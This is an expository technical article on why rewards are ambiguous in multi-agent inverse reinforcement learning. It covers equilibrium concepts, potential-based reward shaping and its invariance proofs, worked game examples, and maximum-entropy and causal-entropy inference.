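# Reward Ambiguity and Potential-Based Shaping in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Games

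## Background: games, equilibria and the inference of rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number that the agent receives at each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of the agent's behaviour and infers the reward. This is hard even with one agent, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. With several agents, each one's behaviour is also partly a response to the others. For example, a driver who brakes at a junction may prefer to drive cautiously, or may only expect the other car not to stop.

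### One agent

The usual model of a single agent is the Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in a state s and the agent picks an action a. The world then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that once the current state is known, the earlier history doesn't help predict the future. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) with which the agent takes each action in each state.

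The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) illustrates the model with a rover on Mars that must bring its samples back to base. The rover can take a steep slope straight to base for a reward of 10, but with probability 0.5 it falls off a cliff and receives −10. The longer route passes two sites. The rover receives −1 for reaching each site, or −3 if it gets stuck on the way, which happens with probability 0.1 before the first site and 0.2 between the first and second. From the second site, it always reaches base and receives the same reward of 10.

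To compare the two routes, the agent needs a rule for adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The standard rule multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ near 0, the agent considers mostly the next step, and as γ approaches 1 it gives more weight to later rewards. Albrecht and colleagues also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the process ends after any given step. With γ = 0.95, for example, the rover's battery has a 5% chance of dying each time the rover moves.

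The state value V(s) is the discounted reward that an agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. Each defines the other:

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Q(s, a)

At γ = 0.95, the second site has value 10 and the first 6.2, so setting out on the long route has value 0.9 × (−1 + 0.95 × 6.2) + 0.1 × (−3), or about 4.1. Taking the slope has value 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q in every state, so here it takes the long route. There may be several optimal policies, but they all have the same value, so "optimal" is a well-defined standard for a single agent.

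### Several agents

A Markov game extends this model to N agents. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as the "stochastic game", a name many papers still use. All the agents see the state and act at the same time. Their joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N) changes the shared state, and each agent i receives its own reward Rᵢ(s, a, s′), which may depend on every agent's action. The model reduces to a Markov decision process when there is only one agent, and to a matrix game, written as a table of payoffs, when there is only one state. Each agent has its own value functions. Qᵢ(s, a) now takes the joint action, and Vᵢ(s) depends on the joint policy, which is the set of rules by which all the agents choose their actions.

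In a game, an agent's optimal action can depend on the other agents' policies. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and both receive 10 if they match and 0 if they do not. We cannot say whether A is optimal for one agent until the other agent's policy is fixed. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) point out in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an equilibrium concept therefore has to replace optimality.

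The most common one is the Nash equilibrium. A policy is a best response if it earns an agent as much as any policy could against what the others are doing, and a Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent plays a best response:

Vᵢ(s) under (πᵢ, the others' policies) ≥ Vᵢ(s) under (πᵢ′, the others' policies), for every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy πᵢ′.

To check whether a joint policy is an equilibrium, we can hold every agent's policy fixed except agent i's and solve the resulting single-agent problem. The solution shows whether agent i could do better by changing its policy. If no agent could, the joint policy is an equilibrium.

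Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, but it may not be unique, and the agents may all prefer another outcome. The matching game has three equilibria: both agents choose A, both choose B, or both toss a fair coin, which gives them 5 on average instead of 10. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs that Albrecht and colleagues use, two agents who cooperate get −1 each and two who defect get −3 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. Defecting gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, even though both agents prefer mutual cooperation. An observer who infers the agents' goals directly from this outcome will wrongly conclude that they wanted −3 each.

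Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, is a looser concept than Nash equilibrium. Each agent receives a recommended action through a shared signal, and no agent can gain by deviating from its own recommendation.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Nash equilibrium also assumes that agents never make mistakes, but agents in real data often do. In the centipede game, two players pass a growing pot back and forth until one of them takes it. In every Nash equilibrium, the first player takes it immediately. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, report that fewer than 10% of laboratory subjects do so. Nash equilibrium therefore gives most of the observed play a probability of zero, which makes it a poor model for inferring rewards from that play.

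McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced the best response with a noisy one. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each agent plays better actions more often, but plays every action sometimes. Write Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) for agent i's action value averaged over what the other agents do in state s. The usual, logit form of QRE is then

πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = exp(Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) / λ) / Σ_b exp(Q̄ᵢ(s, b) / λ),

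where b runs over all of agent i's actions and λ is the temperature, the amount of randomness in its choices. The formula has to hold for all the agents together. Each agent's averages depend on the others' policies, which depend on averages of their own, so a QRE is a joint policy that reproduces itself when every agent responds noisily to it.

The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the effect of the temperature λ. If each agent cooperates with probability p, defecting is worth 2 − p more than cooperating, and the equilibrium condition is p = 1 / (1 + exp((2 − p) / λ)). The solution is p ≈ 0.46 at λ = 10, 0.13 at λ = 1 and 0.02 at λ = 0.5. As the temperature rises without limit, agents choose uniformly at random, whatever their rewards. As it falls to zero, they maximise their expected rewards exactly. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that QRE then approach Nash equilibria, though some Nash equilibria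 may not be reached this way.

A game can still have several equilibria when play is noisy. In the matching game above, tossing a fair coin is the only QRE at temperatures of 5 or more. Below 5 there are three again. At a temperature of 2, for example, the agents may both play A about 99% of the time, both play B about 99% of the time, or both toss a fair coin. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use noisy play partly because it is supposed to ensure a unique equilibrium, but in a game like this one it does so only if there is enough noise.

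The exponential form has a second justification, which maximum-entropy methods build on. Suppose an agent values randomness for its own sake and receives a bonus of −λ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) in addition to its reward, so that rarer actions earn a larger bonus. The agent maximises the average of Q̄ᵢ plus this bonus, and setting the derivative to zero gives log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) / λ plus a constant, which is the QRE formula. Freihaut and Ramponi call games with such a bonus entropy-regularised. In games with many steps, the action values must also include future bonuses.

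Goeree and colleagues use λ for the inverse of the temperature, which they call precision, so a large λ means little noise. Yu and colleagues use λ the same way, but their version of the formula holds the other agents' actions fixed, while the one above averages over them.

### The inverse problem

In the inverse problem, the rewards are unknown. We have the set of states, the actions, the transition probabilities (known or estimated), the discount factor, and a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and joint actions. The goal is to find rewards R₁, …, R_N under which the joint policy that produced the demonstrations is an equilibrium.

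Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the one-agent case and first characterised every reward for which a given policy is optimal. A policy is optimal exactly when, in each state, the action it takes has a Q-value at least as high as that of any other action. For a fixed policy, Q is linear in the reward, so this condition is a set of linear inequalities. Positive multiples and sums of solutions are therefore also solutions. The simplest solution is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

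Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and later authors call the problem ill-posed. Only the all-zero reward is easy to dismiss. The Mars rover takes the long way whether the penalty for falling off the cliff is 10 or 100, so no number of demonstrations from that rover on that slope can show which penalty is correct.

Their remedy was to choose, from the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest possible margin, which a linear program can find. The reward must also have an upper bound, and a further term can be added to the objective to favour sparse rewards (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). These tie-breakers are sensible, but they reflect the analyst's preferences rather than evidence from the observed behaviour.

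In a game the zero reward is just as accommodating: if nobody can earn anything, every joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. QRE improves matters here, since agents with nothing to gain would choose uniformly at random, and zero rewards can then explain only random play. More generally, under QRE the frequencies of actions reveal how strongly an agent prefers one to another. Dividing the formula for action a by the formula for action b and taking logarithms gives

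log [πᵢ(a | s) / πᵢ(b | s)] = [Q̄ᵢ(s, a) − Q̄ᵢ(s, b)] / λ.

The analyst can estimate the left side from demonstrations. The right side is the difference between two values, divided by a temperature that the analyst may not know. Each value combines present and future reward and averages over the other agents. Recovering the reward itself would require several more steps.

### Why the reward and not only the policy

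Imitation learning copies the behaviour instead of inferring the reward, which is simpler and may be enough where nothing is going to change. The reason to infer the reward is that a policy is suited to one particular situation. In the matching game, an agent that always plays A has learned to do so with a partner who plays A. A copy of its policy earns nothing with a partner who plays B, whereas anyone who knows the reward can work out that the agent should switch to B.

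Economists, who call rewards payoffs, want them for the same reason. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, consider a firm deciding whether to enter a market where it has a rival. An analyst who knows the firm's payoffs up to an added constant can compute its best response if the rival behaves differently or the market evolves differently. The analyst still needs the constant to determine how well off the firm is in absolute terms. Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes a similar but more modest claim for robots and software, that a learned reward remains a useful starting point when the new problem differs mildly from the old one, for example by having extra states.

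All of this depends on having recovered the right reward, or one close enough. Suppose engineers make the slope safer, so that the rover falls one time in ten. If the penalty for a fall is 10, the slope is now worth 8, and the rover should switch to it. If the penalty is 100, the slope is worth −1, and the rover should keep to the long way. Both rewards fitted the rover's old behaviour perfectly, but they predict different routes once the slope is safer.

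The other use is to interpret motives. Ng and Russell mentioned finding out what reward a natural system is optimising, and *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning for collective animal movement* (2022) applies the idea to the local rules behind the movement of animal groups. Here the reward is the finding, and there is no later prediction to test it against, so choosing arbitrarily among rewards that fit equally well does more damage.

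In games, reward ambiguity has several sources. One is scale, since doubling an agent's rewards leaves every Nash equilibrium unchanged, and doubling both its rewards and its temperature leaves every QRE unchanged. Another is potential-based shaping, which moves reward between states without changing any agent's preferences among actions. Averaging over other agents' actions can also hide how a reward depends on those actions. Finally, one set of rewards may have several equilibria, so the observed behavior depends partly on which one the agents were playing.

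## Potential-based shaping and why it leaves equilibria unchanged, 1999 to 2011

Potential-based shaping began as a way to speed up reinforcement learning. Many tasks give a reward only at the end. A football-playing agent, for example, may learn nothing until someone scores. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping, but these can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, as Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

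Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of states. Each move gives a reward of −1, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. One step forward and one step back then earns 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can collect reward forever without reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every step back fixes this, because a step forward and back then totals −2, as it did before the bonuses were added. The bonus for a move is then the difference between a number assigned to the state the agent enters and a number assigned to the state it leaves.

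### The theorem for one agent

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made this remedy general. Take any potential function Φ, which gives each state a number, and add to the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The new reward then has the same optimal policies as the old one. This holds even if Φ is a poor guide to the task. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) trace a similar result to Porteus, who published it in 1975 as the "transformation method".

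The proof rests on a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the route.

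Two terms are left. The agent cannot affect Φ(s₀), because it is already in s₀. The other term shrinks to zero if the process never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If episodes do end, the designer has to set the potential of every terminal state to zero, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits to Grześ. Suppose the designer instead gave the bottom of the Mars rover's cliff a potential of 100, and gave zero to the other places where a trip can end. At γ = 0.95, a fall would bring a bonus of 95, which outweighs the penalty of 10, so the rover's best policy would be to take the slope because it might fall.

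With that condition in place, averaging over paths gives, for every policy,

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where the primes mark values under the shaped reward. If one policy earns 3 more than another from state s, it still earns 3 more after shaping. The whole ranking of policies therefore survives, including the near-optimal ones. Within a state, every action loses the same amount, so the differences between actions do not change either.

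Some potentials speed up learning much more than others. If Φ equals the optimal value function, the optimal value of every state becomes zero and the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead. The designer does not know that function in advance, but can often approximate it. For a grid where each move succeeds with probability 0.8, Ng and colleagues set the potential to the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

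Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial value estimates. He studied Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects one entry after each step. He compared a learner that receives shaping bonuses with a second that receives none, but whose entries for each state s start out higher than the first learner's by Φ(s). If both go through the same experiences, they make the same corrections, so their entries for each state s always differ by Φ(s). Most learners choose actions by comparing the entries within a state, so they behave the same way in both cases.

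### From one agent to a game

By 2011 researchers had used potential-based shaping with several agents, but nobody had proved that it left the equilibria unchanged. Two papers did so at about the same time. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, fix the policies of all agents except one. The bonuses lower that agent's return by Φ(s₀) in every sequence of play, so it has a profitable deviation after shaping if and only if it had one before. One agent's bonuses do not enter anyone else's reward, so the Nash equilibria stay the same however many agents receive bonuses.

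Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give each agent i its own potential Φᵢ and work with action values instead of whole sequences. At a Nash equilibrium, agent i's values satisfy

Qᵢ(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′)],

where a is the joint action. Now subtract Φᵢ(s) from both sides. The probabilities sum to 1, so on the right we can move Φᵢ(s) inside the brackets. Then add and subtract γΦᵢ(s′) there as well:

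Qᵢ(s, a) − Φᵢ(s) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s) + γ(Vᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s′))].

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward. The last is γ times the difference between the next state's original value and its potential. So Qᵢ − Φᵢ and Vᵢ − Φᵢ satisfy the same Bellman equation in the shaped game as Qᵢ and Vᵢ do in the original. Qᵢ − Φᵢ is therefore the action value in the shaped game when all players keep their original policies.

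Shaping also gives no agent a reason to deviate from an equilibrium. At an equilibrium of the original game, agent i's average Qᵢ in each state is at least as high under its own policy as under any alternative. Shaping subtracts Φᵢ(s) from both averages, so the inequality still holds. Applying the same argument to the shaped game with −Φᵢ shows that shaping adds no equilibria. The proof doesn't require any relation between the agents' potentials, so Φ₁ and Φ₂ can be chosen independently.

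The same subtraction works for noisy play. For any joint policy, the averaged action value Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) also falls by Φᵢ(s), and

exp([Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) − Φᵢ(s)] / λ) / Σ_b exp([Q̄ᵢ(s, b) − Φᵢ(s)] / λ) = exp(Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) / λ) / Σ_b exp(Q̄ᵢ(s, b) / λ),

because the factor exp(−Φᵢ(s) / λ) cancels. Every QRE of the original game is therefore a QRE of the shaped game at the same temperature, with the same probabilities. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2021) extends the invariance to games with very large populations.

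The potential has to depend on the state and not on the agents' actions. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the example of a designer who encourages cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by giving each agent the sum of both rewards. With the payoffs used earlier, each agent then gets −2 if both cooperate, −6 if both defect, and −5 if only one defects. Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does. The designer may have wanted this, but the agents are now playing a different game, whose only equilibrium is mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection.

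### A two-step example

Two players share one reward function, and γ = 0.9. In the first state, s₀, each chooses Go or Wait. If both choose Go, they move to s₁. Any other joint action takes them to s₂. The reward for either transition is 0. The game ends on the next step, with a reward of 10 from s₁ or 2 from s₂.

Now let Φ be 0 on s₀, 10 on s₁, 2 on s₂ and 0 at the end.

| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
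|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ to s₁ | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| s₀ to s₂ | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| s₁ to end | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| s₂ to end | 2 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |

Under the original reward, going through s₁ is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the start, and going through s₂ is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Under the shaped reward the returns are again 9 and 1.8, but the players receive everything on the first step. (The returns match exactly because Φ(s₀) is zero. With Φ(s₀) = 4, both would be 4 lower.)

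The equilibria also match. If both players choose Go, a player who switches to Wait reduces the return from 9 to 1.8. If both choose Wait, neither can gain by switching alone, since one Go still leads to s₂. So (Go, Go) and (Wait, Wait) are equilibria under both rewards, though both players would prefer the first.

### What "necessary" means

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that potential-based shaping is necessary as well as sufficient, and Lu and colleagues extended it to games. Necessary here means that for any bonus F that is not potential-based, there are some transition probabilities and some original reward for which adding F changes the optimal policy or the equilibria. The same F may leave them unchanged in other games.

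Lu and colleagues prove this by building a game with three states in which only player 1 affects what happens. From s₁, player 1 can move to s₃ directly or through s₂, and the game then stays in s₃ permanently. Suppose the original reward is 2 for the direct move and 0 for every other move, and F adds 4 for the move from s₁ to s₂ and nothing for any other. Player 1 originally takes the direct route, which is worth 2, over the detour, which is worth 0. Adding F raises the value of the detour to 4 and leaves the direct route at 2, so player 1 switches to the detour.

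This works for any F that favours either route. If the original reward for the direct route offsets half of the difference in F between the two routes, adding F reverses the choice. If F is zero for staying in s₃ and gives every detour the same total as the direct route, then it is potential-based, with Φ(s) = −F(s, s₃). Jenner and colleagues similarly prove that, when γ is below 1, a bounded bonus adds up to the same total on every infinite path from a given state if and only if it comes from a bounded potential.

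When an analyst studies one particular game, the transitions are fixed, and reward changes that are not potential-based can also leave optimal policies or equilibria unchanged. For example, raising the rover's penalty for a fall from 10 to 100 does not change its best route, although no potential function produces the new penalty. In the one-shot matching game, giving the first agent an extra 5 whenever the second plays A changes no best response. This bonus is not potential-based either, because shaping in a game with only one state can only add the same constant to every outcome. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given one-agent task, a larger set than the potential-based ones.

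Jenner and colleagues suppose that the analyst knows some moves are impossible but knows nothing else about the transitions. Potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition to the reward, as long as the agent might be able to choose between any two possible next states. Such shaping is therefore the reward ambiguity that remains whatever the transitions are, and a particular game usually adds more.

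### Which equilibrium the learners reach

A single Q-learner that explores enough eventually finds an optimal policy with or without shaping, so a bad potential only slows it down. With several learners, shaping can also affect which equilibrium they reach, because it is equivalent to changing their initial Q-values. Wiewiora showed this equivalence for a single learner, and Devlin and Kudenko extended it to games.

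Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a coordination game with two agents and two actions, *a* and *b*. In the first state, agent 1 alone decides whether to take a safe route, which gives a reward of 9, or a risky one. On the risky route, the agents receive 10 if they then choose the same action and −10 if they do not. Devlin and Kudenko count three equilibria, which are coordinating on *a*, coordinating on *b*, and taking the safe route. The third is an equilibrium only if agent 1 cannot predict agent 2's choice too well. If agent 2 would choose action *a* more than 95% of the time, for example, agent 1 would do better to take the risky route and choose *a*.

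Each group of agents trained in 100 runs of 100,000 episodes. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate in 72% of runs. A second group received a potential of 5 in the first state, 10 after choosing the risky route, 15 after matching, and 0 elsewhere, and learned to coordinate in every run. A third group received the potential of 15 after failing to match instead of after matching. These agents never learned to coordinate and settled on the safe route.

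A fourth group received bonuses that were not potential-based. Its agents got 5 in the first state, 10 for entering the risky route and 30 for failing to match. Leaving aside the 5 that every route earned, failing to match was now worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, compared with 20 for matching and 9 for the safe route. These agents learned to mismatch. The third group's potential also favoured mismatching, but its agents had the 15 subtracted when they left that state, and they never settled on mismatching.

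Even with the bad potential, shaped agents also settled faster, within about 10,000 episodes rather than 29,000, though on a worse equilibrium. The game is tiny and the potentials were chosen to make a point, so the percentages are a poor guide to larger problems. But this one case shows that learners with the same original reward can reach different equilibria depending on their first guesses. Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly describes the guarantee for groups as weaker. Shaped agents may learn different behaviour, but only behaviour they could also have learned without shaping.

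Designers now use potential-based shaping to influence how agents play. In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) train simulated football teams to play in a way that looks sensible to people. Their potential is a score for how well a picture of the pitch matches a written instruction, computed by a vision-language model, which is a network trained on images and text. They report more wins and a more natural style. If the potential leaves the equilibria unchanged, the new style must come from the teams reaching a different equilibrium or from training stopping before they reached one.

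### Rewards that rank outcomes in the same order

Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, consider replacing the reward altogether rather than adding a shaping term to it. They call two rewards total-order equivalent if both rank every pair of trajectories (complete records of play) the same way. If the game and the other agents' fixed policies are deterministic, each of agent i's deterministic policies leads to exactly one trajectory. Agent i's best responses are then the policies that lead to the highest-ranked trajectory, so any reward with the same ranking gives the same best responses. If this holds for every agent, whatever policies the others use, the Nash equilibria are also the same.

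This allows far more than potential-based shaping does, because an order-equivalent reward can change the gaps between returns by any amount. The restriction to games without chance is essential because, once there is chance, an agent's best choice depends on the size of those gaps as well as the order of the outcomes. The rover's two possible penalties for a fall, 10 and 100, put all the outcomes in the same order but make different routes best on the safer slope.

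Randomising opponents cause the same difficulty. Suppose two agents receive 10 each if they both play A, 5 each if they both play B, and nothing otherwise. This game has two equilibria in which they match for certain and a third in which each plays A with probability 1/3. Raising the 5 to 9 keeps the outcomes in the same order but changes that probability to 9/19. The result is therefore best read as covering only equilibria in which no agent randomises.

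Abboud and Gal use it to motivate a training method, but it does not guarantee the method's results. Their algorithm learns a reward by trying to reproduce the original ranking of pairs of trajectories, which it matches only approximately. They tested it on 8, 16 and 32 agents navigating a grid, with the environment's reward delayed by 20 steps. Agents trained this way generally earned more of the original reward than agents trained with a standard distance-based potential or no shaping. The method had no advantage when the reward was not delayed.

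Potential-based shaping is a bigger problem for inference than order equivalence. Under QRE, action frequencies depend on the size of the differences between action values, so an observer can often use noisy play to distinguish two rewards that merely rank outcomes the same way. Shaping leaves those differences unchanged, so rewards that differ only by a shaping term produce the same action frequencies.

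### Why a tool for faster learning is an obstacle to inference

Unlike a designer, who knows the original reward, an analyst who only observes behaviour cannot rule out any potential that the designer could safely have added. In the two-step example, a thousand recordings of (Go, Go) fit both the original reward and the shaped one, so the analyst cannot tell whether the players want to leave s₁ or enter it. Observing the players' mistakes does not help, because each mistake is equally likely under both rewards.

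Each agent has its own potential, with one free number for every nonterminal state, so a game with 3 agents and 100 nonterminal states leaves 300 numbers undetermined. Jenner and colleagues give a rule for picking a single reward from each set of rewards that differ only by shaping. The rule makes rewards easier to compare, but its choice is a convention and does not identify the reward the agents actually had.

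None of this affects predictions as long as the game stays the same, but predictions can go wrong when the transitions change. Suppose that (Go, Go) now leads to s₂ and every other joint action leads to s₁. The players should avoid (Go, Go), because either of them can raise the return from 1.8 to 9 by choosing Wait.

Whether the shaped reward still works depends on how the analyst stored it. If the table lists rewards by state and joint action, it has 9 for (Go, Go) in s₀, 1.8 for every other joint action there, and 0 afterwards. Its best plan is still (Go, Go), which now leads to s₂ and earns 1.8 under the ground-truth reward instead of 9. If the table lists rewards by state and next state, it has 9 for moving to s₁ and 1.8 for moving to s₂, so it correctly favours any joint action except (Go, Go).

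Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified this failure for one agent. When each action has a certain outcome, a shaped reward stored by state and action is

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s),

where T(s, a) is the state that action a led to when the analyst collected the data. The old destination is built into the number, so if the action later leads somewhere else, the potentials no longer cancel. The original reward in our example has no such problem, since it pays 10 for leaving s₁ however the players got there.

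Storing rewards by next state avoids the error only for moves that the analyst has learned about. If the changed game allows a new move, the old behaviour gives no evidence about its reward. Fu and colleagues conclude that an analyst generally cannot use an optimal agent's demonstrations to distinguish a reward from its shaped versions without restricting which rewards to consider. They consider only rewards that depend on the current state alone, and also learn a potential function to account for the shaping.

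## Maximum-entropy inference and the learned potential function for one agent, 2008 to 2018

Early methods for learning rewards from behaviour looked for a reward under which the demonstrations scored higher than every alternative. They do badly when no such reward exists, either because the demonstrator made mistakes or because the analyst's model leaves out something the demonstrator cared about. Maximum-entropy methods instead give every possible course of action some probability and choose the reward that makes the recorded ones most likely.

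### Giving every path a probability

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to predict taxi drivers' routes. They described a route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of these counts with unknown weights θ. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had earlier proposed looking for behaviour whose average counts match the demonstrator's. Such behaviour earns the same reward as the demonstrator's whatever the weights are, but many different mixtures of routes have the same averages.

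To choose among them, Ziebart and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy, which Edwin Jaynes put forward in 1957. It selects the distribution that is as spread out as the constraints allow, so that it favours no route without evidence. When moves have certain outcomes, this gives each path τ with total reward R(τ) the probability

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(R(τ′)) over all possible paths τ′.

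Paths with equal rewards are equally likely. At temperature 1, which the rest of this section also uses, one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Dividing by the sum Z, called the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The maximum-entropy formula differs from a model that makes a noisy choice at each junction using only the value of the best continuation. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The maximum-entropy formula gives each route a probability of one third. In the junction-by-junction model, a driver takes each of the two first roads half the time, so the route with its own first road gets 50% and the two that share a road get 25% each.

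Finding the maximum-entropy distribution turns out to be the same problem as finding the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. The average log-likelihood is

L(θ) = average of R(τ) over the demonstrations − log Z.

Differentiating log Z gives the average counts that the model predicts, so the gradient is

∇L = average counts in the demonstrations − average counts under the model.

If the drivers use interstates more than the model predicts, the next update raises the weight on interstates. Learning stops when the counts agree.

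Z is hard to compute directly because it sums over every path, and four choices at each of 20 steps give over a trillion paths. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them. They work backwards from the destination, adding up exp(reward) over all the paths that can follow each state, and then work forwards to predict how often the driver visits each road. This still requires knowing all the transitions and going through every state again after every update.

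The taxi study recorded 25 drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. It trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. On average, the model's most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance driven, a modest gain over the fastest route (72.4%) and a maximum-margin method (75.3%). Each destination poses a slightly different problem, so the learned costs carried over from one problem to another, though only on the same roads.

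### When outcomes are uncertain

Road networks are unusual in that a driver's choice of turn determines which road comes next. For uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each path's weight by the probability of its random events. They called this an approximation for settings where randomness has little effect on behaviour.

The formula can go wrong, as it does for the Mars rover. Without discounting, the slope gives the rover 10 or −10 with equal probability. The long way gives it 8 with probability 0.72, −4 with probability 0.18 and −3 with probability 0.1. Adding up exp(reward) times probability gives about 11,000 for the slope and 2,100 for the long way, so the formula predicts that the rover will take the slope 84% of the time. The slope's average reward is only 0, compared with 4.74 for the long way, but the formula favors the slope because it treats a lucky outcome as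 something the rover chose.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this. An agent does not know the future when it acts, so they measure the randomness of each action given only the states so far, and call the total causal entropy. The distribution that maximises it, written here with a discount factor, satisfies

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

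V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

These are the usual value equations with a softened maximum. If two actions are both worth 5, then V is 5 + log 2, or about 5.7, where the extra 0.7 is the entropy bonus for choosing at random. The main change is that the first line averages V over the next states. The 2008 approximation instead took the logarithm of the average of exp(V), which gives far too much weight to the best outcome. With the new equations, the rover takes the slope less than 1% of the time.

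Ziebart and colleagues also proved that, among all predictors that use only what has happened so far, this distribution has the smallest worst-case error, measured by log-loss, over behaviours that match the observed features. They tested the method on a simulated helicopter, using five short, deliberately noisy attempts to hover as demonstrations. A controller optimised for the inferred reward did at least as well as the demonstrations, while one based on a maximum-margin method did poorly because no reward made the noisy flights optimal.

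### What the likelihood settles and what it leaves open

For any given reward, these equations have exactly one solution. This removes the ambiguity about behaviour, because a reward no longer leaves the analyst to guess which of several optimal policies the agent follows. It also rules out many rewards that exact optimality allowed. A rover facing a penalty of 10 for a fall would take the slope about once in 115 trips, and one facing a penalty of 100 would practically never take it. (No realistic amount of data would separate 100 from 200.)

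The ambiguity from shaping remains under maximum-entropy inference. Shaping leaves the probability of every action unchanged, as in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), so a reward and its shaped versions have equal likelihood on any dataset, however large.

Nothing else remains, provided the analyst knows the transitions, the discount factor and the temperature. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, attributes this result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it in 2002. Economists had been using the same model under the name of dynamic discrete choice, but they explain the noise as private shocks to the agent's payoffs rather than a taste for randomness. In this model, two rewards r₁(s, a) and r₂(s, a) produce the same policy if and only if

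r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) = γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some potential Φ.

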